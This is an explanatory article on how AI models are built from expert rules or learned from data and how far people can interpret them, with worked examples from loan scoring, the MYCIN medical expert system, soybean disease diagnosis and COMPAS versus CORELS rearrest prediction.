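# How AI systems build models from data or rules, and whether people can understand them

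## What a model is, how it is built and what it means to interpret one

In artificial intelligence (AI), a model is the part of a system that represents some aspect of the world and turns inputs into outputs. A lender's model, for example, represents borrowers and turns an application into an estimate of risk. People build models mainly by writing down what they know as rules or by having a computer fit a model to records of the past, and many working systems combine both. Interpreting a model means finding out what it contains and why it gives the outputs it does. This takes a minute of reading for some models, but research groups have spent years on others and have only partly succeeded.

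### The OECD's account

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory and policy documents in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They found that most of the AI definitions in laws and standards derive from those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries.

The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) describes an AI model as an "actionable representation" of all or part of a system's environment, which can include processes, objects, ideas and people. Model building creates this representation from data, expert knowledge or both. Inference applies the finished model to new data to produce a prediction, recommendation or other outcome. The framework adds that no reality has one correct model. People build different models of the same environment for different purposes,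 each with its own assumptions.

Sun and colleagues point out that the OECD's 2024 definition calls a model a "core component" that produces outputs from inputs, and no longer mentions representing the world. They connect the change to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which are not obviously models of anything. A language model that has only been through its first round of training is at least a model of the text it was trained on. Experiments are needed to find out whether it also contains a model of the world that the text describes.

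The 2022 framework sorts models into symbolic, statistical and hybrid. A symbolic model consists of explicit statements, such as if-then rules, from which a program draws conclusions. In the OECD's example, experts describe the machines, shifts and transport links of a car-engine business with several factories, and a program uses the description to plan production. A statistical model, such as a neural network, contains patterns that a program has extracted from data. A hybrid model combines the two approaches. For example, developers of self-driving cars often write speed limits and permitted turns as rules, then combine them with a vision system that has learned from labelled images.

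The OECD says that the sub-models of rule-based systems are "often easily understood", which makes certain errors comparatively easy to find, while neural networks rely on mathematical relationships that can be "challenging or even impossible for humans to understand". The claim about rule-based systems covers only their parts, and a person can follow every rule in a large collection without knowing what the rules do together. Readable rules also don't need a human author. The OECD's *What is AI?*, a later commentary on its own definitions, notes that decision-tree learning derives symbolic rules from data. The OECD's claim is tested below against ten systems.

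### Two senses of "interpretation"

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019) defines "model interpretation" as the process that "uses the model to make predictions, recommendations and decisions". This definition can mislead because it describes running the model, which the same chapter also calls inference, and the everyday meaning is closer to explaining the model. A few lines later, the chapter moves towards that everyday meaning, saying that during interpretation people can sometimes explain why a model made a particular recommendation, but that in other cases explanation is almost impossible.

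*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on neural networks, defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. From here on, "interpretation" has the meaning researchers give it, which is working out what a model contains and why it gives the outputs it does. "Inference" means running a finished model on a new case. A loan officer who enters an application and gets the output "refuse" has performed inference. Working out what in the model produced the refusal is interpretation.

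### Eight loans, three models

The OECD often uses credit scoring as an example because a scoring system can draw on both borrower data and human rules, as its *How artificial intelligence works* describes. The example here uses eight invented loans. The debt ratio is the share of monthly income that goes to existing debts, and the late payments are those from the past year.

| Loan | Debt ratio | Late payments | Outcome |
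|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | Repaid |
| 2 | 20% | 1 | Repaid |
| 3 | 30% | 0 | Repaid |
| 4 | 30% | 1 | Defaulted |
| 5 | 40% | 2 | Repaid |
| 6 | 40% | 3 | Defaulted |
| 7 | 50% | 2 | Defaulted |
| 8 | 50% | 3 | Defaulted |

A loan officer could write a rule from experience, without looking at the table: refuse anyone with two or more late payments.

A program could instead learn a threshold. Suppose it considers only the debt ratio and tries a cut-off in each gap between the recorded values. For each cut-off, it counts the mistakes: borrowers who repaid but would be refused, and borrowers who defaulted but would be accepted. Cut-offs at 25%, 35% and 45% make two mistakes each. The records don't determine which of these to use, so the programmer has to supply a rule for breaking ties. If the rule is to take the middle value, the learned model refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 35%.

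The third model, a logistic regression, uses both variables and gives a probability. It multiplies each variable by a number called a weight, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = −4.636 + 0.0927 × debt ratio + 0.927 × late payments

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Fitting the model means finding the three numbers that make the eight recorded outcomes as probable as possible. The numbers shown are the result for this table, and a person can read them. One more late payment adds 0.927 to the score, which multiplies the odds of default by about 2.5, and ten more percentage points of debt have the same effect. If the lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 50%, it can apply the whole model by hand. It divides the debt ratio by ten, adds the number of late payments, and refuses the applicant if the total is above five.

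The three models make the same decisions on all eight past loans. They accept loans 1 to 4 and refuse loans 5 to 8, so they are all wrong about loans 4 and 5.

Suppose a new applicant has a debt ratio of 40% and no late payments. The lender would accept the applicant under the officer's rule but refuse under the learned threshold, because 40 is above 35. If the programmer had broken the tie in favour of 45%, the lender would accept under the threshold too. The logistic regression gives a score of −4.636 + 3.708, or −0.928, which corresponds to a 28% chance of default, so the lender would accept.

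So models with identical track records can work differently, and the difference appears in cases unlike the old ones. Barez and colleagues point out that two neural networks can likewise produce the same outputs even though one relies on a sound method and the other on a shortcut that fails in new conditions. Anyone can tell the loan models apart by inspecting them.

### Neural networks, probes and interventions

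The logistic regression above is the smallest possible neural network, a single neuron. A neuron is a computing unit that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant together, and passes the total through a simple function. The output is called the neuron's activation. Larger networks arrange neurons in layers, with the activations of one layer serving as the inputs of the next, and large language models have billions of weights. If the loan model had three neurons that each took in the debt ratio and the late payments, and a fourth that combined their activations, it would have thirteen adjustable numbers instead of three. A reader could no longer find the effect of a late payment in a single weight, because that effect would run through three neurons at once and might depend on the debt ratio.

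A program sets these weights during training by gradient descent. It starts from arbitrary weights, runs the network on examples and measures the error as a single number. For each weight, it then calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the process, often millions of times. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The designers choose the layers, the examples and the measure of error, but they do not set the weights by hand.

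Most current language models use a network design called the transformer. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and neurons then process the result. The output is a probability for every token that might come next.

Researchers can look inside such a network with a probe, a small model, often another logistic regression, trained to read a chosen property from the network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. In the loan table, for example, everyone with a debt ratio above 35% has at least two late payments, and nobody below 35% has more than one. A probe given the threshold model's output could therefore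 identify with perfect accuracy which of these eight borrowers have two or more late payments, even though the threshold model never receives that variable.

Researchers can catch the error by intervening. They change one thing, in the input or inside the model, and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Inside a network, they may set an activation to zero, replace it with the activation from a different input, or push it in a chosen direction. The test is easy with the threshold model. If we change loan 8's three late payments to none, the model still refuses it, but if we change the debt ratio to 30%, the model accepts it. Barez and colleagues treat this step from correlation to cause as the dividing line between describing a network's contents and explaining how it works. They also warn that a successful intervention may identify one pathway to a behaviour and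 miss others.

### What counts as understanding

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without settling what the word meant, and separated several meanings of transparency. The strictest is that a person can simulate the model by taking the inputs and weights and working through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. All three loan models pass this test. But passing depends on a model's size, so Lipton concluded, contrary to the OECD's claim, that rules, linear models and decision trees are not interpretable by nature. An unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The comparison of methods in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can still follow them. Even in a big tree, any one applicant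 passes through only a short chain of questions, so a person can check a single decision without being able to follow the whole model.

A weaker demand is that each part makes sense by itself. Every input, weight and calculation should have an intuitive description, such as "each late payment adds 0.927 to the score". This rules out models whose inputs are themselves obscure. It also invites overconfidence, because a weight's meaning depends on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example, the association between flu and vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. In the loan example, removing the debt ratio and refitting the regression to the same eight borrowers raises the weight on late payments from 0.927 to 1.74, because that weight now also captures part of the debt ratio's contribution to the score.

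Lastly, a person might understand the learning procedure. Mathematicians know the shape of the fitting problem for linear models and can prove that training arrives at a unique solution. For deep networks, Lipton wrote, researchers had no such guarantee that their methods would work on a new problem. Even someone who understands gradient descent perfectly could have no idea what a particular network has learned through it.

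Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish understanding a model's structure from connecting that structure to what a field already knows. The distinction matters wherever a model is supposed to teach people something. We can see the loan regression's entire structure, but it contains nothing about why people with late payments default. Only knowledge of borrowers could settle whether the pattern reflects bad habits, a lost job or the small sample.

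### Faithfulness

Suppose the lender uses the threshold model, refuses borrower 8, and sends a letter giving the three late payments as the reason. That explanation is false, because the model doesn't receive data on late payments, but the borrower and a regulator would probably believe it.

In the terms of Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), the letter is plausible, meaning that it convinces people, but unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg regard this combination as potentially the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on such an explanation in a decision about a defendant. Asking people whether an explanation seems good therefore cannot measure its faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg hold supposedly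 readable models to the same standard, treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still has to be verified.

They also doubt that explanations of complex models can be perfectly faithful. Any explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong about some inputs, and they therefore ask for degrees of faithfulness. The degree is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that a network's reasoning cannot be observed directly and that every available test is indirect and relies on its own assumptions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. The lender's letter fails this test because it would wrongly lead a reader to expect that a borrower with a 50% debt ratio and a clean payment record would get the loan.

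Under a stricter standard, used in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), an explanation is faithful if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when researchers alter the model or its input. The paper also requires that training has prepared the model for the altered states, which guards against drawing conclusions from states the model would never normally be in. Some researchers instead check a verbal description of a network's activations by testing whether a second program can rebuild the activations from the words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a description can be good enough to identify an internal state and still be wrong about what the state does. The objection seems right, since "the borrower with three late payments and a 50% debt ratio" identifies loan 8 exactly but doesn't indicate which fact led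 to the refusal.

The OECD framework asks how easily and thoroughly people can understand a model, and adds "by whom". That addition is easy to skip, but the engineer who built a model, the doctor or chess player who knows its subject, and the person whose application it has just refused may each understand something different about it, or nothing. Three questions therefore apply to every system:

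- How did people build the model: from rules, from data, or from both?
- How did people interpret it, and did they test their account against the model's behaviour?
- Who understood what: the whole model, some of its parts, or only the procedure that produced it?

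## MYCIN: a medical model written by experts as rules

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on treating serious infections. Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues built it at Stanford University in the 1970s, first for infections of the blood and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to choose drugs for these infections before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to estimate from partial evidence which organisms were likely and which drugs would work against them. MYCIN was a symbolic model in the OECD's sense, and its builders wanted doctors to be able to question it, so it is a fair first test of whether people understand rule-based models as easily as the OECD suggests.

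### Rules and certainty factors

Most of the medical knowledge came from specialists. According to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, an expert would state a piece of knowledge in English and a programmer would rewrite it as an if-then rule in the programming language LISP. The team also used published case series and the records of three hospitals, and the collection grew to about 500 rules.

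Rule 36, a typical rule, applies to an organism grown from a patient's sample. If the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard dye test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it belongs to the group called bacteroides.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Facts about the patient also had certainty factors, and doctors could type a number beside any answer they were unsure of. When a rule had several conditions, MYCIN took the lowest certainty among them and multiplied the rule's certainty factor by it. If the doctor were half sure that the organism was anaerobic, rule 36 would support bacteroides at 0.3 instead of 0.6.

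Often two rules supported the same conclusion. If one gave it a positive certainty of x and the other a positive certainty of y, MYCIN combined them as

x + y(1 − x)

Suppose the first rule gives 0.7, which is 0.3 short of full certainty. A second rule with a strength of 0.4 adds four tenths of that 0.3, or 0.12, for a total of 0.82. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, and the total can't exceed 1 however many rules are added.

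The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* presents the real case of a 34-year-old Stanford patient with meningitis. One rule, which depended on the patient having caught the infection in hospital, raised the certainty that treatment should cover the bacterium *E. coli* to 0.74. Another rule, based on a low white-cell count, raised it to 0.93. The formula gives this result if the second rule alone would have given a certainty of about 0.73, since 0.74 + 0.73 × (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.93.

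The meaning of 0.93 is less clear. Van Melle writes that certainty factors are not conditional probabilities, although they draw informally on probability theory. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, adds that in many rules they mix judgements of likelihood with judgements of cost and benefit. For instance, an expert might give an organism a higher number because missing it would be dangerous. So a doctor could repeat every step of the arithmetic without knowing what the result measured. By contrast, the weights in the loan regression came from recorded outcomes through a stated procedure.

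### Backward chaining, step by step

MYCIN did not run through its rules from first to last. It started from something it needed to establish and looked for rules that could establish it, a method called backward chaining. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, follow one organism through the process:

1. The goal is to identify the organism. The program retrieves every rule whose conclusion concerns an organism's identity.
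2. Rule 9 could identify it as Neisseria, but only if it is round. This organism is a rod, so the rule fails.
3. Rule 3 compares an organism with the known members of its category. The category is still unknown, so finding it becomes a new goal.
4. Rule 37 can supply the category if the organism is gram-negative, is a rod, can grow with or without oxygen, and did not infect the patient in hospital. The first three conditions hold. The fourth is unknown and becomes another goal.
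5. No rule can settle where the patient caught the infection, so the program prints a question for the doctor.

If the doctor answers that the infection did not start in hospital, MYCIN can apply rule 37, which assigns the organism to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, with a strength of 0.8. The program was only 0.8 certain that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, so the certainty of the conclusion drops to 0.64 if the other conditions are certain. Rule 3 can then pick out the members of that family whose properties match. If the doctor doesn't know the answer, MYCIN ignores rule 37 and goes on to other rules.

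### WHY and HOW

Instead of answering the question in step 5, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then displayed rule 37 in English, listing the three conditions it had already established separately from the one it was asking about. A second WHY moved up a level and displayed rule 3, which needed the category. Typing HOW and the number of a condition moved down a level and displayed what that condition was based on. MYCIN showed that rule 27 had supported the condition about oxygen at 0.8, and that the doctor had entered the dye test result in answer to question 11.

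*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that these commands grew out of a debugging command Shortliffe had added, which printed the current rule in LISP. The group realised at its weekly meetings that an English version would be useful to doctors. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added HOW. Doctors could also type simple questions after a consultation. If a doctor asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, for example, it displayed the relevant rule and the condition that had failed.

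MYCIN could not have produced the lender's false letter about late payments, because it generated its English text from the same rule it was executing. The conditions it showed the doctor were therefore the ones that determined the conclusion. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes these answers as accurate accounts of part of the reasoning, and points out that a user who wanted the overall scheme had to call up all the rules involved.

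### The blinded evaluation of 1979

Good explanations would be of little use if MYCIN's advice were bad. An earlier evaluation was encouraging, but the judges knew which advice came from the program. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, published by Yu, Fagan and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979, removed that source of bias.

A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. Five Stanford infectious-disease faculty members, a research fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from a written summary. The researchers ran MYCIN on the same summaries and included its prescriptions along with the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then judged the ten prescriptions for each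 case, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 |
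| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5%. MYCIN also covered every treatable organism, as did three of the faculty members and the patients' own doctors. The patients' doctors did so partly by prescribing more drugs than necessary.

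MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80, which is too little to call it the better prescriber. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but a medical student's score of 30% helps explain it. A safer conclusion is that the program did about as well as specialists on ten hard cases. The 65% figure also reflects disagreement among the judges. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin. The other four wanted a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

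### What doctors wanted from such a program

MYCIN never went into clinical use, and the evaluation could not show whether doctors would accept a program like it. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 to 2. The physicians rated the ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42, followed by availability at any time and place, at 1.14. They rated never making an incorrect diagnosis at −0.45, so on average they did not think a program had to be infallible to be acceptable.

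The respondents were probably more curious about medical computing than most doctors. Eighty-five had signed up for a course on the subject, and the other 61 were the 41% who returned a questionnaire sent to Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors. The survey also asked about explanation in general, so a doctor who rated it highly may have had in mind something quite different from a printout of rule 37.

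### What the rules left out

Clancey's tutoring program, GUIDON, used MYCIN's rules as course material for medical students. Clancey writes that it was "completely surprising" how little the explanation facility could do for a student. The plan had seemed straightforward because the rules came from experts, worked well and appeared in English.

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. A student can read this rule in a second and apply it without error, but it doesn't include the reason. Clancey explains that tetracycline accumulates in growing bone, through a chemical process called chelation, and can permanently blacken a child's teeth. Because this is an undesirable change to the body, the doctor should avoid the drug. MYCIN could print the age condition and the advice against tetracycline, but its model did not contain the steps linking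 them.

The omission matters most in unusual cases. Clancey notes that experts can break a rule when the situation calls for it because they can reason about its justification. A doctor needs to know about the harm to teeth to judge whether an infection that nothing else will cure justifies breaking the rule.

When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or gave slow and tentative reasons, so the specialists weren't withholding explanations. The intermediate steps behind the tetracycline rule are the same for every child, so a practising doctor doesn't need to go through them. There is also no natural place to stop filling them in, since the chain soon leads into chemical bonding. How much of the chain an explanation should contain depends on what the listener already knows, and MYCIN had no information about that.

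The rules also left out strategy. Rule 543 has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. Their order makes no logical difference, but backward chaining took them in the order in which the rule's author had written them, so MYCIN established that the patient had meningitis before it considered whether bacteria were the cause. The author's reason for that order appears nowhere. When several rules served the same goal, MYCIN generally tried them in numerical order, which had no medical meaning. A student watching the questions could not tell which part of the sequence to imitate.

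Other conditions looked medical but served another purpose. One rule required that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition kept the program from asking whether a child drinks, and had nothing to do with how alcoholism leads to infection. The rules also didn't record how their concepts were related. Clancey observes that the knowledge base contained no explicit statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

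Some rules did have a written justification. In the sample consultation, rule 280 counts against the fungus cryptococcus in patients of certain races who have visited an area where another fungal disease is common. The attached justification is that these patients are more susceptible to the other disease. The reader still has to infer that this makes cryptococcus less likely. Clancey wrote a program that filled such gaps for 40 diagnostic rules about bacterial meningitis by linking each condition to a stage of infection. For the rule about alcoholism, for example, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences.

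In Gambhir and colleagues' terms, MYCIN's users could see the model's structure but had to connect it to medicine themselves. An infectious-disease specialist could often do this, but a student could not. Even programmers and doctors found the rules difficult to modify if they had not written them, although the designers had chosen rules partly because they were supposed to be easy to change.

### Expert rules against learned rules

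Getting the rules out of experts was slow. *An Overview of Some Recent Machine Learning Research and Applications* (Metfessel and O'Rorke, 1990) describes interviews that could go on for months because specialists and programmers lacked a common language, and because much of what experts know is tacit. Van Melle reports that doctors new to MYCIN often had trouble with backward chaining, although some later felt that writing rules had made their own decisions more consistent.

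If experts find it easier to diagnose cases than to explain how they do it, a program might learn the rules from their diagnoses. Michalski and Chilausky compared the two approaches on soybean diseases in 1980. Plant pathologists described how they diagnose these diseases, and the researchers turned the descriptions into one set of formal rules. A learning program derived the other set from a few hundred plants that pathologists had already diagnosed. A later section covers this kind of program.

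*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) explains how the rules work. In the experts' rule for powdery mildew, time of year, abnormal leaves and mildew on the upper leaf surface make up 80% of the score, and dry, warm weather makes up the other 20%. A plant examined in August with all the main signs, normal rainfall and normal temperature satisfies one of the two weather conditions, so it scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. A related disease, downy mildew, scores 0.79 for the same plant. The system gives powdery mildew as its first choice and, because the scores are close, downy mildew as an alternative. The learned rules use a different scoring scheme, which combines alternative sets of symptoms for one disease by the same formula as MYCIN's certainty factors.

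On 340 test cases, the results were as follows:

| | Experts' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among the choices given | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of choices given | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The experts' rules nearly always included the right disease but often did not rank it first. This fits the idea that pathologists could name the relevant symptoms more easily than they could say how much each should count. The researchers' 80–20 weighting, their own way of turning the experts' words into numbers, may also have caused some of the ranking errors.

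People could read both sets of rules, but the learned ones are odder. A human description of purple seed stain in the 1983 article mentions purple seeds in September or October. The learned rule gives two ways to reach the same diagnosis, and the second doesn't mention purple. It requires only normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size. That may well be enough to identify the right disease in records that cover a limited set of diseases, but a grower who met a seed disease outside that set could get a confident wrong answer.

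Learning from examples still required experts. Pathologists had diagnosed the training cases, and the researchers had chosen 41 characteristics of the plants and their surroundings for the system to use, such as leaf spots and rainfall. Bloomfield, criticising similar programs, argued that deciding which characteristics are relevant takes the same slow reflection on expert knowledge that learning from examples was supposed to avoid. This is true of choosing the characteristics, but the soybean program still spared experts from working out how to combine them, which seems to have been where their own rules fell short.

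The exact size of the gap is hard to confirm. Marion Edwards tried to recalculate the results for the experts' rules from a public copy of the data and failed, according to notes passed on in *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992). The copy evidently differed from the original. In 144 cases it described a plant's stem as both normal and lodged, meaning fallen over, probably because someone had swapped the codes for yes and no. Edwards also noticed that the two sets of rules contradicted each other on the disease phyllosticta leaf spot, where the experts' rule required normal or high rainfall and the learned rule required normal or low. The conflict was easy to find because both rules were readable. Edwards could not tell which rule was correct, because the public data contained only low and normal rainfall for that disease, while a second file from Michalski's group contained only normal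 and high.

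## Predicting rearrest: a proprietary score and a three-line rule list

The soybean program learned its rules from plants that pathologists had already diagnosed. Nobody can know in advance who will commit a crime, but courts have records of which defendants the police arrested again. The best-known comparison between a secret model and a readable one uses such records from Broward County, Florida.

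### COMPAS and the Broward County records

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will reoffend. Northpointe, now called equivant, developed it in 1998. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), COMPAS has since assessed over a million people. The answers to its 137 questions come from defendants and their criminal records. The software produces scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

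*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, made the records public. The journalists obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and checked whether they faced new criminal charges over the next two years. The file covers 7,214 people. Of the 6,907 with complete records, 46% faced a new charge in that time.

The formula is secret. ProPublica reported that the company had named some inputs, such as education and employment, but would not share the calculation. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, describe an attempt to reconstruct it from the outside. The company's guide for practitioners gives the violent-crime risk score as a weighted sum of factors including age and history of violence, but omits the weights. The equation implies that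 the score falls in a straight line with age, but the Florida scores did not. The company replied that the equation was only an informal description. It also pointed out that every agency using COMPAS can see how the scoring works, though the person being scored cannot.

COMPAS is therefore opaque in a different way from a large neural network. Experts designed it, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, judged from its documentation that people could read the formula if the company published it. Even the number of inputs is disputed. Critics often cite all 137 questions, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says most of them concern a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. The violence score uses at most 26.

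### Learning rules one split at a time

Most programs that learn rules from records work greedily. They find the single question that best separates the outcomes, divide the records by the answer, and repeat the process within each group. Here are twelve invented defendants:

| Under 25 | Prior offences | Out of work | People | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
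| Yes | No | No | 2 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 2 | 0 |
| No | No | No | 2 | 0 |

A common measure of uncertainty is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of a group that the police rearrested. It is zero when everyone in the group had the same outcome and highest, at 0.5, when the group is evenly divided. For the full group of twelve people, p is one third and the uncertainty is 0.444.

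Splitting by age gives seven people under 25, four of them rearrested, with an uncertainty of 0.490, and five older people with an uncertainty of zero. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.286. Splitting by prior offences gives the same result. Splitting by employment gives six unemployed people, four of them rearrested, and six employed people, none of them rearrested, for a weighted average of 0.222. The program splits by employment first because that reduces uncertainty the most.

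The program then has to separate the four rearrested people from the other two who were out of work. One of those two has no prior offences and the other is over 25, so the program needs both remaining questions and uses three in total. Two would have been enough, because the police rearrested everyone under 25 with prior offences and nobody else. A greedy program can't find this shorter rule, since it never reconsiders its first choice.

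On real data, greedy methods can add many more unnecessary conditions. Rudin writes that they might use 200 where five would give the same accuracy. When a greedy method gives a poor result, it is also hard to tell whether no short, accurate model exists or the program missed it. Leo Breiman, who helped invent the greedy program CART in 1984, gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that the B applies to CART and that better trees may have existed for the same data.

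### CORELS: searching every list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, set out to remove that doubt. Their program, CORELS, produces rule lists, in which the first rule that applies to a person decides the prediction. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = error + λK

The error is the share of training records that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules, and λ is a penalty for each rule. With the λ of 0.005 used for Broward County, an extra rule has to correct the predictions for at least half a percent of the roughly 6,200 training records, or about 31 people.

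CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, such as being 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences. There are about 1.8 million ways to put three of them in order and 25 billion ways to order five, so it can't test every list individually. It has to discard most of them in bulk. With invented numbers, the main step works like this:

1. The best list so far has three rules and an error of 33.5%, so its R is 0.335 + 0.015, or 0.350.
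2. CORELS considers lists that begin with a certain pair of rules. Those two rules already misclassify 34.5% of all the records. Later rules can't correct these mistakes, because the first rule that applies always decides.
3. Any list with this beginning must therefore have an R of at least 0.345 + 0.010, or 0.355.
4. That is worse than 0.350, so CORELS discards every list that begins with the pair.

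CORELS uses other proofs to eliminate more lists. For example, a rule that applies to less than 0.5% of the records can never correct enough errors to offset its penalty. When CORELS has examined or discarded every possible list, the best one it has found is provably optimal. Rudin reports that the search took under a minute on the Broward data. The proof applies only to the training records, the available conditions and the chosen λ, so it doesn't guarantee anything about new defendants.

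This is the published list:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The last line is a default and doesn't count as a rule. In the paper's results, the second rule covers ages 21 to 22, which matches the age groups in the data. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on ten overlapping portions of the records. Seven runs gave essentially these three rules, and the other three added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences.

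### Accuracy against COMPAS, other programs and lay people

On records held back from training, the CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of a new charge. The half-point gap is much smaller than the variation between the ten tests, so the two are tied. Neither is very accurate, since predicting no new charge for anyone would have been right for 54% of these people.

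Angelino and colleagues also tested eight other learning programs, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. CART, which uses a greedy search, did about as well as the rest, so the exhaustive search gained no accuracy here. But the exhaustive search did establish that no other list built from these conditions has a lower R on the training records.

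In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS's predictions with people's. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) recounts that 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants and predicted who would reoffend. The descriptions gave sex, age, current charge and previous offences. Participants averaged 62% accuracy, against 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression to seven variables, which reached 66.6%. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, a version using only age and number of previous convictions performed almost identically to COMPAS.

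Predicting rearrest was easier in the experiment than it is in a courtroom, because participants saw a few highly predictive facts and learned after every case whether they had been right. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with and without that feedback, and also asked about violent crime, which is rarer.

| Predictor | Accuracy, any new arrest | Accuracy, violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
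| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody is arrested | 52% | 89% |

The first column confirms Dressel and Farid's result. In the second column, people did much worse than the models because they overestimated the risk of violent crime, but the models were no more accurate than assuming that nobody would commit one. Accuracy is a poor measure when the outcome is rare, so Lin and colleagues also tested how well people and models ranked defendants by risk. In one dataset with fuller case descriptions, the half that people considered riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. The half chosen by an existing risk tool contained 74%, and the half chosen by a logistic regression contained 80%.

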